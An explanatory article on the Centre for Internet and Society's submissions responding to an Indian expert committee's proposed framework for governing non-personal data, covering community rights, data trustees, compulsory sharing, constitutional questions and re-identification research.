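# The Centre for Internet and Society's comments on India's non-personal data governance framework

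## What the committee proposed and why CIS responded

The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) is a non-profit research organisation, founded in Bengaluru in 2008, that studies the internet and digital technology in India. In September 2020 and January 2021, its researchers commented on a plan that a committee of experts had drawn up for the Indian government. The committee proposed a national law on data that identifies no individual, such as weather readings, traffic counts or hospital statistics without patients' names. The law would give communities rights over data about them and make companies share some of the data they held. CIS agreed that India needed rules for this kind of data but disagreed with much of the committee's design.

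The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) created the committee by a memorandum of 13 September 2019 and asked it to study non-personal data and suggest how the central government should regulate it. MeitY's *Report by the Committee of Experts on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework* (2020) lists eight members, six of whom were officials or people from business. Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, chaired the committee. The other members were Debjani Ghosh, president of the software industry association NASSCOM; Lalitesh Katragadda, founder of Indihood; the academic Ponnurangam Kumaraguru; Parminder Jeet Singh of the non-profit IT for Change; Neeta Verma, head of the government's National Informatics Centre; and two senior civil servants, one from MeitY and one from the department for industry and internal trade.

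### What counts as non-personal data

The committee started from the Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019 (the PDP Bill), which was then before Parliament and which the government later withdrew. The bill covered personal data, meaning data that can identify someone, and called that person the data principal. All other data was non-personal. Some of it had never concerned an identifiable person, and the committee's examples include weather data and readings from sensors on industrial machines. The rest began as personal data and became non-personal when someone anonymised it by removing or blurring identifying details until individual events could no longer be identified.

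The committee accepted that most datasets in the data economy mix personal and non-personal data, and it left these mixed datasets under the PDP Bill wherever the two were inextricably linked. An anonymised dataset would also return to the PDP Bill if anyone re-identified the people in it, meaning they worked out who those people were.

### The case for sharing

The committee's economic argument starts from the non-rivalry of data, meaning that one organisation can use a record of road traffic without leaving less of it for others. The holder can still prevent others from using it, and the committee counted the resulting loss to the public as a harm in itself. It reasoned that governments need data for policy and public services, and that private companies hold much of what they need. It did not expect market forces alone to make that data available.

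The committee then pointed to concentration. A platform that collects data on its users can improve its service, attract more users and collect more data, which may leave a gap too wide for a start-up to close. The committee cited estimates that American firms made up 73% of the world's 70 largest platforms by market value, that Google and Facebook together controlled about 60% of internet advertising in the United States, and that Amazon had 37% of online retail there. These figures measure market value and sales, not how much data a company holds or how much of its success the data explains, so the inference that dominant platforms are also dominant data holders rests mostly on the committee's reasoning about network effects.

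Finally, the committee argued that because a community "typically produces the data" that companies capture, the benefits should go to India and that community as well as to the collector. It named a right to draw economic and other value from the data and a right to eliminate or minimise harm from it. With personal data, the data principal exercises such rights. Anonymised data and data about machines or rainfall have no data principal, so the committee gave the rights to the community. It defined a community broadly, as any group of people with common interests and purposes who interact socially or economically, whether they live in one place or meet only online.

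The committee gave some weight to companies' claims. It credited strong intellectual property rights and "various data related privileges" with much of the past innovation, and it wanted to keep incentives for new businesses. Its two drafts differ considerably in how much weight they give these claims.

### The first report

The committee released its first report on 12 July 2020. It sorted non-personal data into three classes, according to *Expert Committee Report on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework*, a summary by the independent research group PRS Legislative Research. Public non-personal data was data that the government collected or generated, or that came from publicly funded work, such as anonymised land records and vehicle registrations. Community non-personal data was raw, factual data from a community of people. Private non-personal data came from a company's own processes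 and included the insights and algorithms it had developed. The classes were not fully distinct, since PRS listed the datasets of municipal corporations as community data, although a municipal corporation is itself a public body.

A community cannot sign a request or argue with a regulator, so the committee proposed that a data trustee act for it. The trustee would be the "closest and most appropriate representative body", according to *Member Consultation*, a summary of the first report that the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body, prepared for its members. This would usually be an arm of central, state or local government. The health ministry, for instance, would be trustee for data on citizens' health. The data custodian would be the company or public body that collected, stored or used the data. A new regulator, the Non-Personal Data Authority, would oversee both trustees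 and custodians.

The first report allowed requests for data on three grounds:

- A sovereign purpose covered national security and legal requirements.
- A core public interest purpose covered policy-making and the delivery of public services.
- An economic purpose covered requests meant to level the playing field between businesses, or to let others make commercial use of the data for a fee.

If a custodian refused to share data, the Authority would decide by weighing the social, public or economic benefit of sharing. Companies would not have to share algorithms or proprietary knowledge. PRS Legislative Research and DSCI summarize the draft's payment rules differently. According to PRS, a company would receive nothing for raw data, but a "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" price where its own processing had added significant value. DSCI said companies would also be compensated for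 sharing data in the public interest, on the ground that private investment in valuable datasets would otherwise fall.

The Quint reported that Gopalakrishnan was asked at a press conference about the government's wide access to data. He replied that custodians would have to share raw data by default, including with the government, which could itself be a custodian or a trustee.

### The revised report

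The committee received more than 1,500 responses. Its revised report, dated 16 December 2020, kept the Authority and the idea of community rights but greatly narrowed the new duty to share data. Custodians would have to supply data only for high-value datasets, which are pooled collections that benefit the community at large and that a trustee shares as a public good. The committee listed many qualifying aims, including poverty alleviation, urban planning and the creation of start-ups.

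The committee kept the three purposes but changed them. It proposed nothing new for sovereign purposes, since existing laws already let the government demand data, and it gave the Authority no say over such demands. It made no recommendation on sharing for business purposes, by which it meant exchanges between for-profit companies, because companies already shared data with each other. The public good was therefore the only ground for new obligations. Companies that only process data for a client, such as cloud providers and outsourcing firms, would not have to share the client's data.

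The committee also tried to separate its proposed law more clearly from the PDP Bill. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, observed in *Tracking India's Approach to Data Governance from Localization to Stewardship of Data* (2021) that India had already tried once to govern non-personal data. According to PRS Legislative Research, a provision of the PDP Bill let the central government order any entity to hand over non-personal data for targeting services or making policy. The committee wanted Parliament to delete this provision and deal with the matter in the new law. The committee also changed its position on consent. In July it had wanted people to consent to having their data anonymised, but in December it asked for a notice and a chance to opt out, with effect only for the future.

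In the first step of the new sharing process, any organisation that handles more data than a threshold set by the Authority would have to register as a "data business" and submit metadata, meaning the names of the fields it collects but not their contents. For a hospital, these might be patient name, age, weight and symptoms. The Authority would keep the metadata in a directory that organisations registered in India could search but not download, so that people could see what data exists and who holds it.

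Next, a government body or non-profit organisation finds something useful in the directory and proposes a high-value dataset, with itself as trustee. The Authority considers whether the dataset would serve the public interest, whether the applicant has the capacity to run it, and whether a minimum number of community bodies have expressed interest. The applicant must also consult the public. Each dataset has one trustee, though a trustee may run several datasets. The revised report gives trustees a more practical role than before, since they now build and maintain a database as well as exercise the community's rights.

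The trustee then sends requests to all the major custodians in the field. The requests must be specific and tied to the dataset's purpose. A custodian must comply, and may charge for anonymising, aggregating and transferring the data but not for collecting it. It does not have to hand over trade secrets or data whose release would probably violate the privacy of individuals or groups. If a custodian refuses a request, the Authority adjudicates, which is the only adjudicating role the committee gave it in the sharing process.

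Once the trustee has pooled the data, any public or private organisation registered in India can apply to use it, though individuals cannot. The trustee may charge a nominal fee. This access limits what the revised report conceded to business, because a company that cannot use the scheme to demand data directly from a competitor can still ask a trustee for a pooled dataset to which the competitor had to contribute.

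How much detail custodians must supply depends on the type of data and on who collected it. MeitY published the committee's rule as a table, which comes down to this:

| Level of data | Collected by a private company | Collected by a public body |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data: complete dataset | Not shared | Not shared |
| Raw data: selected fields | Shared | Shared |
| Aggregates, such as averages | Shared | Shared |
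| Inferred data, such as insights from advanced analysis | Not shared | Shared, except in cases of national security |

The committee illustrates the rule with ride-hailing. A non-profit agency becomes trustee of a transport dataset and wants to solve a city's traffic problems. It works with the Directorate of Urban Land Transport and the city police, and asks every major ride-hailing platform for the start time, end time and location of trips. Each trip record is raw data, so the agency can have these fields but not the platform's complete trip database. It could also ask for a daily total of trips in each locality, which is an aggregate, but not for the platform's forecast of tomorrow's demand, because the platform infers that with its own algorithms. How often the platforms must send new data depends on what the traffic project needs.

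Under the committee's access rules, a rival ride-hailing company or a start-up registered in India could then apply to the agency for the pooled data, although the trustee has to make sure that the dataset is used only in the community's interests. The example also shows how closely "non-personal" data can relate to a person's life, since each row describes a journey that somebody made, even though the requested fields contain no names.

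Many organisations besides technology platforms were likely contributors. In another of the committee's examples, the health ministry builds a dataset on obesity. It asks employers for the body mass index of staff in wellness programmes, and asks online shops and food manufacturers for their sales of high-calorie food.

### The two submissions

CIS responded to both drafts. Its response to the first, dated 13 September 2020, was *Inputs to the Report on the Non-Personal Data Governance Framework*. Aayush Rathi, Aman Nair, Ambika Tandon, Pallavi Bedi, Sapni Krishna and Shweta Mohandas wrote it, and Sumandro Chattapadhyay reviewed it. It covers the draft clause by clause, from the government's role in data markets to the membership of the Authority.

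A smaller group wrote the second submission, *Comments on the Report on the Non-Personal Data Governance Framework* (Nair, Bedi and Sinha, 2021), which responded to the revised report and is dated 31 January 2021. Aman Nair and Pallavi Bedi had worked on the first submission, and Anubha Sinha was new. Arindrajit Basu reviewed the second submission. It opens with economic and social objections to the framework as a whole, then comments on the sections about communities, trustees, custodians, the Authority and copyright.

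Neither submission opposed regulation in principle. In its summary of the second, CIS said it was "beyond doubt" that India needed a framework for the rights of individuals, businesses and the state over the use of non-personal data, and asked for greater clarity and deliberation before any of the proposals became law. Rathi and colleagues had already welcomed the committee's interest in collective privacy (the idea that data can harm a group as well as a person) as the start of an overdue discussion. Nair and colleagues credited the committee with explaining how a trustee would be approved, which the first report had left vague.

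CIS's researchers objected to the mechanisms the committee proposed. They doubted that a government body could speak for everyone in a community, that compulsory sharing would weaken the dominance of the largest platforms, and that anonymisation would protect the people behind the data. The committee had suggested piloting the scheme with health data, which Rathi and colleagues considered so sensitive that they told it to drop the idea entirely.

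## Community data and data trustees: who may act for a community

### The case for community rights

The committee modelled community data rights on existing laws that give groups a claim to things no single person made. In an appendix to MeitY's revised report, it pointed to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty whose Nagoya Protocol gives countries and communities rights over the genetic resources of their plants and animals. India's Biological Diversity Act lets communities share the benefits of these resources and help govern them through local committees. Indian mining law created non-profit trusts that share benefits with communities in mining areas, and forest law lets communities use forest resources sustainably.

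The committee drew five principles from these laws. A community has a right over resources associated with it, outsiders need its consent to use them, and it shares in the benefits. The community also takes part in governing the resources, and open records of them help prevent misuse.

The committee extended this reasoning to data in steps. It argued that if a community has rights over its genetic data, it should also have economic rights over its other health data, and then over data about its social and economic behaviour, which makes up most of what digital platforms collect. The committee added that these rights should not interfere with a collector's own use of the data. This is easier to ensure with data than with timber, because two parties can use the same records.

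Parminder Jeet Singh of IT for Change, who sat on the committee, had argued separately that communities should own data as a commons. Mishra and Agarwal (2026), in *The emerging framework for non-personal data protection in India*, draw on Singh's work to set out the commons argument, which starts from the claim that no single company generates non-personal data. Their example is Google Maps, which depends on phone makers, internet providers, government traffic systems and the people who carry the phones, as well as on Google's technology. Supporters of a commons conclude that everyone should have access to the data, and many want neutral intermediaries to manage it.

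The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, an Indian think tank, also favoured community-centred governance. Aniruddh Nigam, a research fellow there, gave a personal defence of the idea in *Exploring community data rights over non-personal data*, describing it as a demand for distributive justice. He argued that buyers and sellers create the sales data Amazon holds but have no say in its use, and that no small start-up could collect data on that scale. Nigam still called the committee's version of community rights "essentially hollow". He thought the committee had assumed that whatever belongs to the community ultimately belongs to the state. He saw this as a reason to improve the concept, and cited Elinor Ostrom and Sheila Foster's research on commons as evidence that communities can govern shared resources fairly and efficiently.

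The committee's analogy shows that a law can recognise a collective right without naming an individual owner, but it is much weaker on who holds that right. Anivar Aravind, a software engineer, raised this problem at a panel that Shweta Mohandas of CIS moderated in January 2021. *Interrogating community, public good and data trusts in NPD V2* (Bawa, 2021) reports his observation that India's forest law and its law on village government in scheduled areas make clear who the community is and how it governs its resources. A community such as "Indian citizens with diabetes" is very different in these respects.

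The committee also did little to apply the principle of consent. When it explained how the five principles had shaped its proposals, it gave examples for all except consent. Its sharing process does not require a community to agree before a trustee collects data about it. The closest equivalents are a public consultation and a requirement that a minimum number of community bodies express interest.

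### Groups that do not know they exist

Rathi and colleagues objected that the committee discussed collective privacy without defining a collective or what privacy would mean for one. The committee's examples concerned groups that the law already recognises, or people who share a known trait such as sexual orientation. The examples covered only harm by private actors, and CIS wanted the committee to consider harm by the state as well. CIS also feared that the committee was weakening the individual right to privacy that the Supreme Court had set out in its Puttaswamy judgment.

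The revised report exempted data whose release would violate a group's privacy, but it gave no test for deciding when that happens. CIS did not propose a definition either, and it acknowledged that drawing the legal limits would be hard.

A community is hard to define partly because data analysis can create new groups. The committee's definition requires common purposes and some interaction, which assumes that the members already have something to do with each other. Nair and colleagues quoted the researcher Vidushi Marda, who had told the committee that, through algorithmic profiling, some communities "come into existence unbeknown to the very individuals that make up that community". They also cited the policy research organisation Dvara Research, which had criticised the first report for assuming that people know which groups they belong to.

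Suppose the committee's proposed obesity dataset recorded the district of each buyer of high-calorie food, and a health insurer used it to raise premiums wherever sales were highest. Residents who never buy such food would pay more too. They would share an interest in fighting the increase, but they might have no common purpose and no dealings with one another, so they would probably not meet the committee's definition of a community. The trustee could refuse the insurer in the community's interests, but it would first have to realise that these residents were a group that could be harmed.

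Kovacs and Jain, in *Reclaiming the person in non-personal data*, a submission from the Internet Democracy Project, found the definition too specific because it treats groups as stable. Uber users, for instance, may look like one community but contain many groups with competing interests. The definition is also too broad, in their view, because any set of people with common interests can claim the same status as a historically marginalised people. Kovacs and Jain contrasted this with Māori and First Nations organisations that seek control over whether anyone collects data about their people.

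Their argument also shows a limit in CIS's proposal that communities appoint their own trustees, because people cannot appoint anyone to represent a group they do not know about. Kovacs and Jain thought trustees were of little value for groups that algorithms create, and asked for other protections, including transparency about automated decisions, audits of algorithms and the power to impose sanctions. India's later data protection law may not protect these groups either. I-CONnect's *Looking Beyond Individual Privacy* warns that the law's focus on identifiable individuals could leave out inferences from aggregate data.

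### One trustee, divided interests

Even where a community plainly exists, its members may want different things. CIS discussed the committee's example of diabetes, in which the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare is trustee for data on the disease among Indian citizens. Rathi and colleagues pointed out that the interests of a small, disenfranchised community within that population might conflict with the majority's. They asked whether the trustee would have to protect every group or only serve the largest number of people.

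CIS did not say how the interests might diverge. As a hypothetical example, the ministry might ask hospitals for the age, district, diagnosis and treatment of their patients. Most people with diabetes would probably gain, because researchers could compare treatments and the ministry could plan supplies. A poor community with an unusually high rate of diabetes might worry that employers or insurers would use published figures against its members. It might also want the ministry to collect extra data on its access to clinics, which would matter little to anyone else. A dataset designed around the average patient could expose the community to discrimination and still leave out the data on clinics.

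The revised report keeps the diabetes example but does not answer CIS's question. Each dataset still has a single trustee, with a duty to "the concerned community".

The committee allowed for smaller trustees. A citizens' group in Whitefield, Bangalore, could run a dataset on the area's solid waste, and a farmers' organisation could run one on soil and rainfall in its district. The community in the diabetes case could also apply to run a dataset about itself if it had a registered non-profit body with the necessary staff. The community would still have no control over the ministry's dataset. Its members could opt out of anonymisation, but each person who did so would make the community less visible to researchers.

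In another of the committee's examples, an industry body such as NASSCOM could become trustee of a skills registry covering all IT professionals in India. NASSCOM represents the companies that employ those professionals, and its president sat on the committee. The committee named the industry and start-ups as the beneficiaries and did not mention what the professionals might gain or lose.

### How to choose a trustee

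CIS asked that communities appoint trustees through clear and representative mechanisms. The committee instead gave the decision to the Authority. Community bodies would only express interest, and the committee did not say how many must do so or what counts as a community body.

A simple vote would not protect the minority in the diabetes case. Rathi and colleagues recognised that direct selection could leave marginalised groups unrepresented. Kovacs and Jain wanted rules to ensure that all sections of a community have a place in the trustee body. They cited India's village councils as imperfect evidence that this can work, because the councils have given women and disadvantaged castes and tribes a greater voice in local development.

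The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Data Stewardship for Non-Personal Data in India* proposed the most detailed alternative, a board of trustees with separate sub-committees for organisations that supply data, organisations that use it and members of the community. The sub-committees would help to write the trust's policies and might nominate board members, while other committees would be open to everyone in the community. The minority in the diabetes case could object there before the ministry released anything, though they might not prevail. A trust would also cost money, and Vidhi wanted pilot projects to establish how it could pay for itself. Vidhi planned to start with data on buses in Delhi.

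A further difficulty is that, under the first report, a government body could request data and also make itself the trustee. Joshi (2020), in *Non-Personal Data*, similarly described that report's data trusts as pools of data managed by public authorities. Rathi and colleagues accepted that a government body might seem a reasonable choice of trustee "at face value", and a health ministry does have national reach and expert staff.

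Under the revised report, a ministry would need the Authority's approval to become a trustee and could no longer appoint itself. It could still supply data, collect other organisations' data as trustee, and use the result to make policy. Mishra and Agarwal ask how a community could enforce its rights if the health department both supplied harmful data and acted as the community's trustee. They wanted applicants to prove that they had no conflict of interest, a test the committee left out. They also see a risk that powerful companies could set up their own non-profit trustees. The committee foresaw that some trustees might gather many datasets and try to influence the regulator, but it left the Authority to deal with that in future.

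### Duty of care and the right to complain

The committee's main safeguard against a bad trustee or custodian was a "duty of care" to the community. CIS considered this too vague in both submissions. Nair and colleagues noted that the revised report did not define "harm" or "public good", and that it distinguished "active" from "accidental" misuse of data without explaining either.

The duty requires custodians to use the best anonymisation standards, follow safe procedures for sharing and quickly remedy accidental harm. But the committee defined the specific duty to prevent harm in terms of re-identification. In the diabetes case, an insurer could use accurate averages against a community without identifying anyone, so neither the hospital nor the ministry would clearly have breached that duty. The committee also did not explain how a community would enforce its broader right to eliminate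 or minimise harm.

CIS proposed requiring custodians to uphold the economic and fundamental rights of data principals. This would give courts a firmer standard to apply than "care". But the proposal does not fit well with a scheme in which non-personal data has no data principal, or with CIS's own point that data can harm people as a group.

Vidhi wanted trustees to owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act in the interests of the people they represent, and wanted ordinary community members to be able to enforce those duties. It warned that no legal form in existing Indian law met all its requirements. Non-profit companies, for instance, could not readily owe enforceable duties directly to the public, and the law on public trusts did not clearly cover data. The committee nonetheless relied on non-profit companies, societies and trusts for private trustees.

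Rathi and colleagues wanted any individual to be able to complain about a trustee, and wanted impartial bodies that could penalise or remove trustees. The revised report requires each trustee to set up a grievance procedure for the community. A community can also complain to the regulator about harm from data sharing, but only through a non-profit organisation.

Kovacs and Jain observe that an individual can rarely prove harm when the value of data lies in combining many people's records. This is a reason to let organisations complain, but it does not justify excluding individuals. A member of the minority in the diabetes case could complain to the health ministry about the ministry's own conduct, or find a non-profit willing to approach the Authority. Even then the outcome would be uncertain, because the committee set out no procedure for removing a trustee and let the Authority adjudicate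 only refusals to share data.

### The Authority and the police

In both submissions, CIS asked for civil society organisations to have adequate representation on the Authority, because of the unequal power between the state and the people the data is about. The committee did not adopt this. It wrote that the government should create the Authority "with industry participation", and it mentioned experts from "society" only as members of an advisory body on innovation and standards. The omission matters more because the committee said the Authority would focus on unlocking the value of data, unlike the planned data protection regulator, which would concentrate on preventing personal harm.

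The two sides disagreed more about government access. The first report allowed the government to request data for crime mapping, crime prevention and investigations. Rathi and colleagues argued that police should obtain such data only with a court's express permission, since blanket executive access would make misuse more likely. They also wanted to replace the broad category of "national security" with terms drawn from the Constitution.

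The revised report keeps the same policing purposes. It lets the government decide case by case how detailed the data should be, without review by the Authority, and says most requests are likely to combine personal and non-personal data. Nair and colleagues did not discuss the subject again in the second submission.

The committee fairly answers the charge that it created a new police power by pointing out that existing laws already cover such requests. But the scheme could make those powers more useful, because the metadata directory would show the police where to look and trustees would pool records previously scattered across many companies. If the police wanted a dataset from a government trustee, the scheme's main protection would be the trustee's own duty to the community.

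Mishra and Agarwal cite the London Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix as a warning. Experts believe that it combined personal data with indicators such as musical taste and presence in certain neighbourhoods, and that it mainly targeted Black people. The case supports CIS's demand for outside review, although a court examining requests one at a time might still miss a pattern of harm to a group.

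### Does the Constitution support community rights?

The committee based its law on Article 39(b) of India's Constitution, one of the Directive Principles that guide state policy. Under the article, the state should distribute the "material resources of the community" to serve the common good. To argue that these resources include data, the committee cited the 1977 case *State of Karnataka v. Ranganatha Reddy* for the view that they include everything of value or use in the material world.

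The benefit would be considerable because Article 31C protects laws that give effect to certain Directive Principles from challenge under Article 14 (equality) and Article 19 (freedoms, including the freedom to do business). Neither CIS submission questioned this argument, but it has since become much weaker.

The broad reading came from a minority opinion by Justice Krishna Iyer, as the legal website Supreme Court Observer's *Nature of Private Property* explains. A later bench adopted it, and in November 2024 nine judges reconsidered it in a dispute over a Maharashtra law that let a public board acquire dilapidated buildings in Mumbai. In the Supreme Court of India's *Property Owners Association & Ors. v. State of Maharashtra & Ors* (2024), Chief Justice D.Y. Chandrachud wrote for seven of the nine. The majority held that private property can be a material resource of the community, but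 rejected Iyer's view that everything which meets material needs qualifies. Courts must now look at the particular resource, and the majority listed four factors to consider:

- the nature and characteristics of the resource
- its effect on the community's well-being
- its scarcity
- the consequences of its concentration in private hands

No published analysis appears to apply this ruling to data. Mishra and Agarwal, writing more than a year later, describe the committee's reliance on Article 39(b) but do not mention the ruling. Its likely effect therefore has to be inferred from the four factors.

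Data meets some of these factors more clearly than others. Hospital or traffic data can affect a community's well-being, and the committee's argument about dominant platforms is directly relevant to concentration. Scarcity is harder to show because copying data does not use it up, although one company may be the only source of a particular dataset. Ride-hailing records from a whole city would probably qualify more easily than sensor readings from one firm's machines. This case-by-case test suits the revised report's focus on selected high-value datasets better than the first report's wider sharing duties, but under it the committee could no longer assume that data as a whole qualifies.

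The ruling would not stop Parliament from passing a data-sharing law. The majority held that Article 39(b) does not confer legislative power, and that the power to acquire private resources comes from other sources, including eminent domain (the state's power to take property for public purposes). The committee had already called eminent domain an inadequate basis on its own, partly because data crosses borders. Law and Other Things' *A Discussion on Property Owners Association v. State of Maharashtra* criticises the court for failing to engage with eminent domain, so the ruling may offer little guidance on how far the doctrine could support compulsory data sharing.

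All nine judges agreed that Article 31C remains in force. It protects laws under Article 39(b) and (c), not 39(a) and (b) as the committee stated. The error matters because the government could try to defend a data-sharing law under 39(c), which the committee also quoted. That clause is directed against the concentration of wealth and the means of production, and the dispute over "material resources" does not arise under it. The government would then have to show a real connection between compulsory sharing and reduced concentration, and CIS doubted that sharing would do much to weaken the largest platforms.

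## Compulsory sharing: effects on competition and privacy

### How shared data might help new firms

The committee expected shared data to help new firms compete. It argued in an appendix to MeitY's revised report that companies with the largest pools of data have "unbeatable" advantages.

Its most specific evidence came from speech recognition studies, which found that five times as much recorded speech cuts transcription errors by 10% or more. On these figures, a firm with a fifth of the leader's data might make only slightly more errors. How much a start-up would gain from shared data probably depends on what it sells.

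In one of the committee's examples, car makers supply road data from their vehicles' sensors, and a trustee combines it with public traffic data. A start-up then uses the pooled dataset to recommend safe routes with fewer bumps. The start-up gets data it could not have collected itself, though it still has to find customers.

### Investment, small firms and faulty data

Rathi and colleagues warned in their 2020 submission that compulsory sharing could reach the huge volumes of data that companies collect about their own assets, products and services, although such data rarely keeps competitors out. Companies that had to share it might invest and innovate less. Small firms might lose whatever advantage their own data gave them, while richer competitors could afford to use everyone's. Companies might also pass on faulty data. CIS had no objection to opening up metadata, but it wanted the committee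 to analyse the effects sector by sector before imposing a general duty to share the data itself.

The committee's second draft addressed some of these concerns. Trustees would send requests to the major custodians in a field, so the smallest firms would probably have to supply little data. The committee also exempted trade secrets and proprietary information about a company's internal processes and productivity, which would keep much factory data out of the scheme. It did not add a check on whether the data companies supplied was accurate.

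The objection about investment remains strong where data is expensive to collect. Custodians could not charge for collecting data, because the committee regarded collection as part of their ordinary business. This is reasonable for a ride-hailing platform, which has to record trips to operate, but much less so for a company that sends out sensor-equipped cars to map potholes and earns its revenue from the map. A competitor could obtain selected fields of that data from a trustee for a nominal fee.

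Another of the committee's appendices summarises a method for telling such cases apart. The economist Jens Prüfer proposed measuring how "data-driven" each industry is by studying what attracts users and what determines the quality of the product. Governments would then require sharing only in highly data-driven industries. The committee cited this framework while discussing how to define a data business, but never made it a condition for sharing. CIS's request for sectoral analysis therefore still applies, because the Authority would assess whether a dataset served the public interest but would not have to assess whether a lack of data was keeping competitors out.

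### Network effects and public utilities

In the second submission, Nair and colleagues argued that sharing would not be enough to change digital markets. They described many of these markets as natural monopolies, where one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. They also doubted that shared data would offset the network effects that benefit Facebook, Amazon and Google, whose services become more valuable as more people use them. They wanted the government to break up such companies or, preferably, regulate them as public utilities. Regulators of electricity or water companies typically control prices and require the companies to serve all customers, but CIS did not explain what the equivalent would be for a social network or an online shop.

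The argument is most convincing for social networks. A new network with a copy of Facebook's anonymised data would still lack the friends and relatives who keep people on Facebook. Search engines are different, because people do not need their friends to use the same one, and records of searches and clicks can directly improve results. Neither Nair and colleagues nor the committee distinguished between these cases, and the committee treated network effects and large data holdings as parts of the same problem.

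CIS's two economic arguments can both be true if the costs and benefits of sharing fall on different companies. The pothole-mapping firm could lose the return on its investment while Facebook kept its users. But if sharing barely affects the largest platforms' position, it is unlikely to discourage them from investing, so the argument about investment must apply mainly to other firms. The two submissions are harder to reconcile on policy. Public utility regulation would burden the companies it covered far more than data sharing would, and CIS did not discuss how it would affect investment. A sectoral analysis could have connected the two arguments by identifying which markets need such regulation and which need only shared data, but Nair and colleagues did not repeat the earlier request for one.

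### Data appropriation and data maximisation

Nair and colleagues also raised the issue of "data appropriation", their term for companies receiving most of the economic benefit from data about other people. Social media companies, for instance, collect data in exchange for services they describe as free. CIS pointed out that an Indian government review of competition law concluded in 2019 that the law's definition of price already covers payment in data. In CIS's other example, a company uses a community's data to improve a product and then charges more for it than that community can afford.

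The committee wanted communities to benefit as much as the organisations that collect data, but its mechanism gives them access to data and no share of the revenue. For example, a start-up could use soil and rainfall records pooled by a farmers' organisation to sell advice that only large farms can afford. The trustee must ensure that the dataset serves the community, so it might be able to refuse access or insist on a lower price. The committee did not say whether that duty covers the price of the finished product. CIS identified the problem but did not propose a remedy.

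CIS also objected that making data available to everyone would leave companies with the same incentive to collect as much as possible. It called this data maximisation and contrasted it with the EU's principle of data minimisation, under which organisations collect only the personal data they need. Another concern was function creep, where data collected for one purpose is gradually used for others.

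This is hard to reconcile with the first submission, since companies that invest less in data because they have to share it would presumably collect less of it. In the committee's examples, trustees also request only fields that custodians already collect, so the scheme would not oblige anyone to gather more. The concern about purpose is better founded, because the committee's proposed notice would inform people that companies might anonymise their data and use it "for other purposes", but companies would not have to specify those purposes.

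### Favouring Indian firms

Under the first report, the Authority would ensure a level playing field for "all Indian actors". Rathi and colleagues warned that this could breach India's obligations to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members generally must not discriminate between trading partners or between foreign and domestic products and services. They also asked whether the Indian subsidiary of a foreign multinational would count as Indian. A breach was not certain, because in services WTO members must treat foreign and domestic firms equally only in the sectors where they have committed to do so. CIS did not examine India's commitments.

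The revised report settles the question about subsidiaries by opening datasets to any organisation registered in India. The committee warned that this could let large Indian-registered companies under foreign control become "disproportionate users" of the datasets, since they would have the engineers and computing power to exploit data that a small start-up might struggle to use. It left the Authority to consider a response. Restricting companies because of their foreign ownership would revive the trade objection, but doing nothing might strengthen the dominant platforms that the scheme was meant to weaken.

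### Did the EU retreat from compulsory sharing?

To support their economic case, Rathi and colleagues claimed that the EU had once championed compulsory sharing but now seemed reluctant to pursue it because studies suggested it was counterproductive. They did not name the studies, and the EU has since moved towards compulsory sharing.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022, requires very large platforms designated as "gatekeepers" to share certain data. Google's parent company, Alphabet, must give other search engines data on what people search for, see and click on. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission set out how Alphabet must do this. According to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026), Google has to start sharing by January 2027, so it is too early to measure any effect on competition.

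The EU's Data Act, adopted in 2023 and applicable since September 2025, lets users of connected products, such as cars and farm machinery, have the data those products generate passed to another company. It also lets public bodies demand privately held data when there is an exceptional need, although in November 2025 the Commission proposed limiting this power to public emergencies. Even the narrower power would go further than EU law did when CIS wrote its comments.

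CIS was therefore wrong about the EU's direction, but the European laws resemble the targeted approach it recommended. They impose duties on particular platforms and products, and have no equivalent of a trustee who can request data from any industry. India could also avoid the trade problem by excluding companies because of their market power, whatever their nationality, as the Data Act does by barring gatekeepers from receiving data under its user-sharing rules.

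### How easily can people be re-identified?

Both submissions argued that anonymised data may never be completely anonymous, and both cited *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019). The study tested a common defence of anonymisation, which is that if a published dataset covers only some of the population, someone who finds a record matching a person they know cannot be sure it is that person's, because somebody outside the dataset might match too.

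Rocher and colleagues built a statistical model that uses a partial dataset to estimate how common each combination of attributes is. If *p* is the probability that a randomly chosen person has a certain combination, the chance that nobody else in a population of *n* people shares it is (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). In a population of one million, a person with a one-in-a-million combination has about a 37% chance of being unique. Adding an attribute that only a tenth of people with that combination share would raise this chance to about 90%.

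Rocher and colleagues checked the model on 210 populations drawn from census and survey data. They then applied it to a case in which the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used postcode, date of birth and sex to find the medical records of William Weld, a governor of Massachusetts. They estimated that this match had a 77% chance of being correct, and that knowing how many children Weld had would have raised it to 99.8%. Their main result is that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique.

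This finding greatly weakens the argument that a dataset is safe because it is incomplete. An attacker still has to know a person's attributes to find them, so the finding does not mean that anyone can identify 99.98% of people in any dataset. Many of the committee's high-value datasets would contain far fewer than 15 fields about each person. The committee seems to have relied on the same study, since its warning that anonymised data can still put people at risk cites a science news item from the day the study was published.

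### The test of Google's search data

The EU's order to Alphabet provides more direct evidence, because it combines compulsory sharing with anonymisation. The Commission's measures remove user identifiers and exact times, but keep the date and text of each search. Every word in a search, including names, must be on a list of terms that at least 50 signed-in users have searched for. Each combination of language, location and device type must apply to at least 1,000 signed-in users. Recipients must also agree by contract not to re-identify anyone.

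Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Anonymous in Name Only*, examined six months of data treated in this way. When they combined the search text with the date, location, language and device, about 44% of the Irish records were unique. They found it easy to identify some of the people searching. A search of the Spanish data for "my name" produced thousands of very specific personal names, and combining these with details such as a birth year led them to dozens of private individuals. In the Irish data, repeated requests for directions from the same postcode led them to a house, a family business registered there and the name of its manager.

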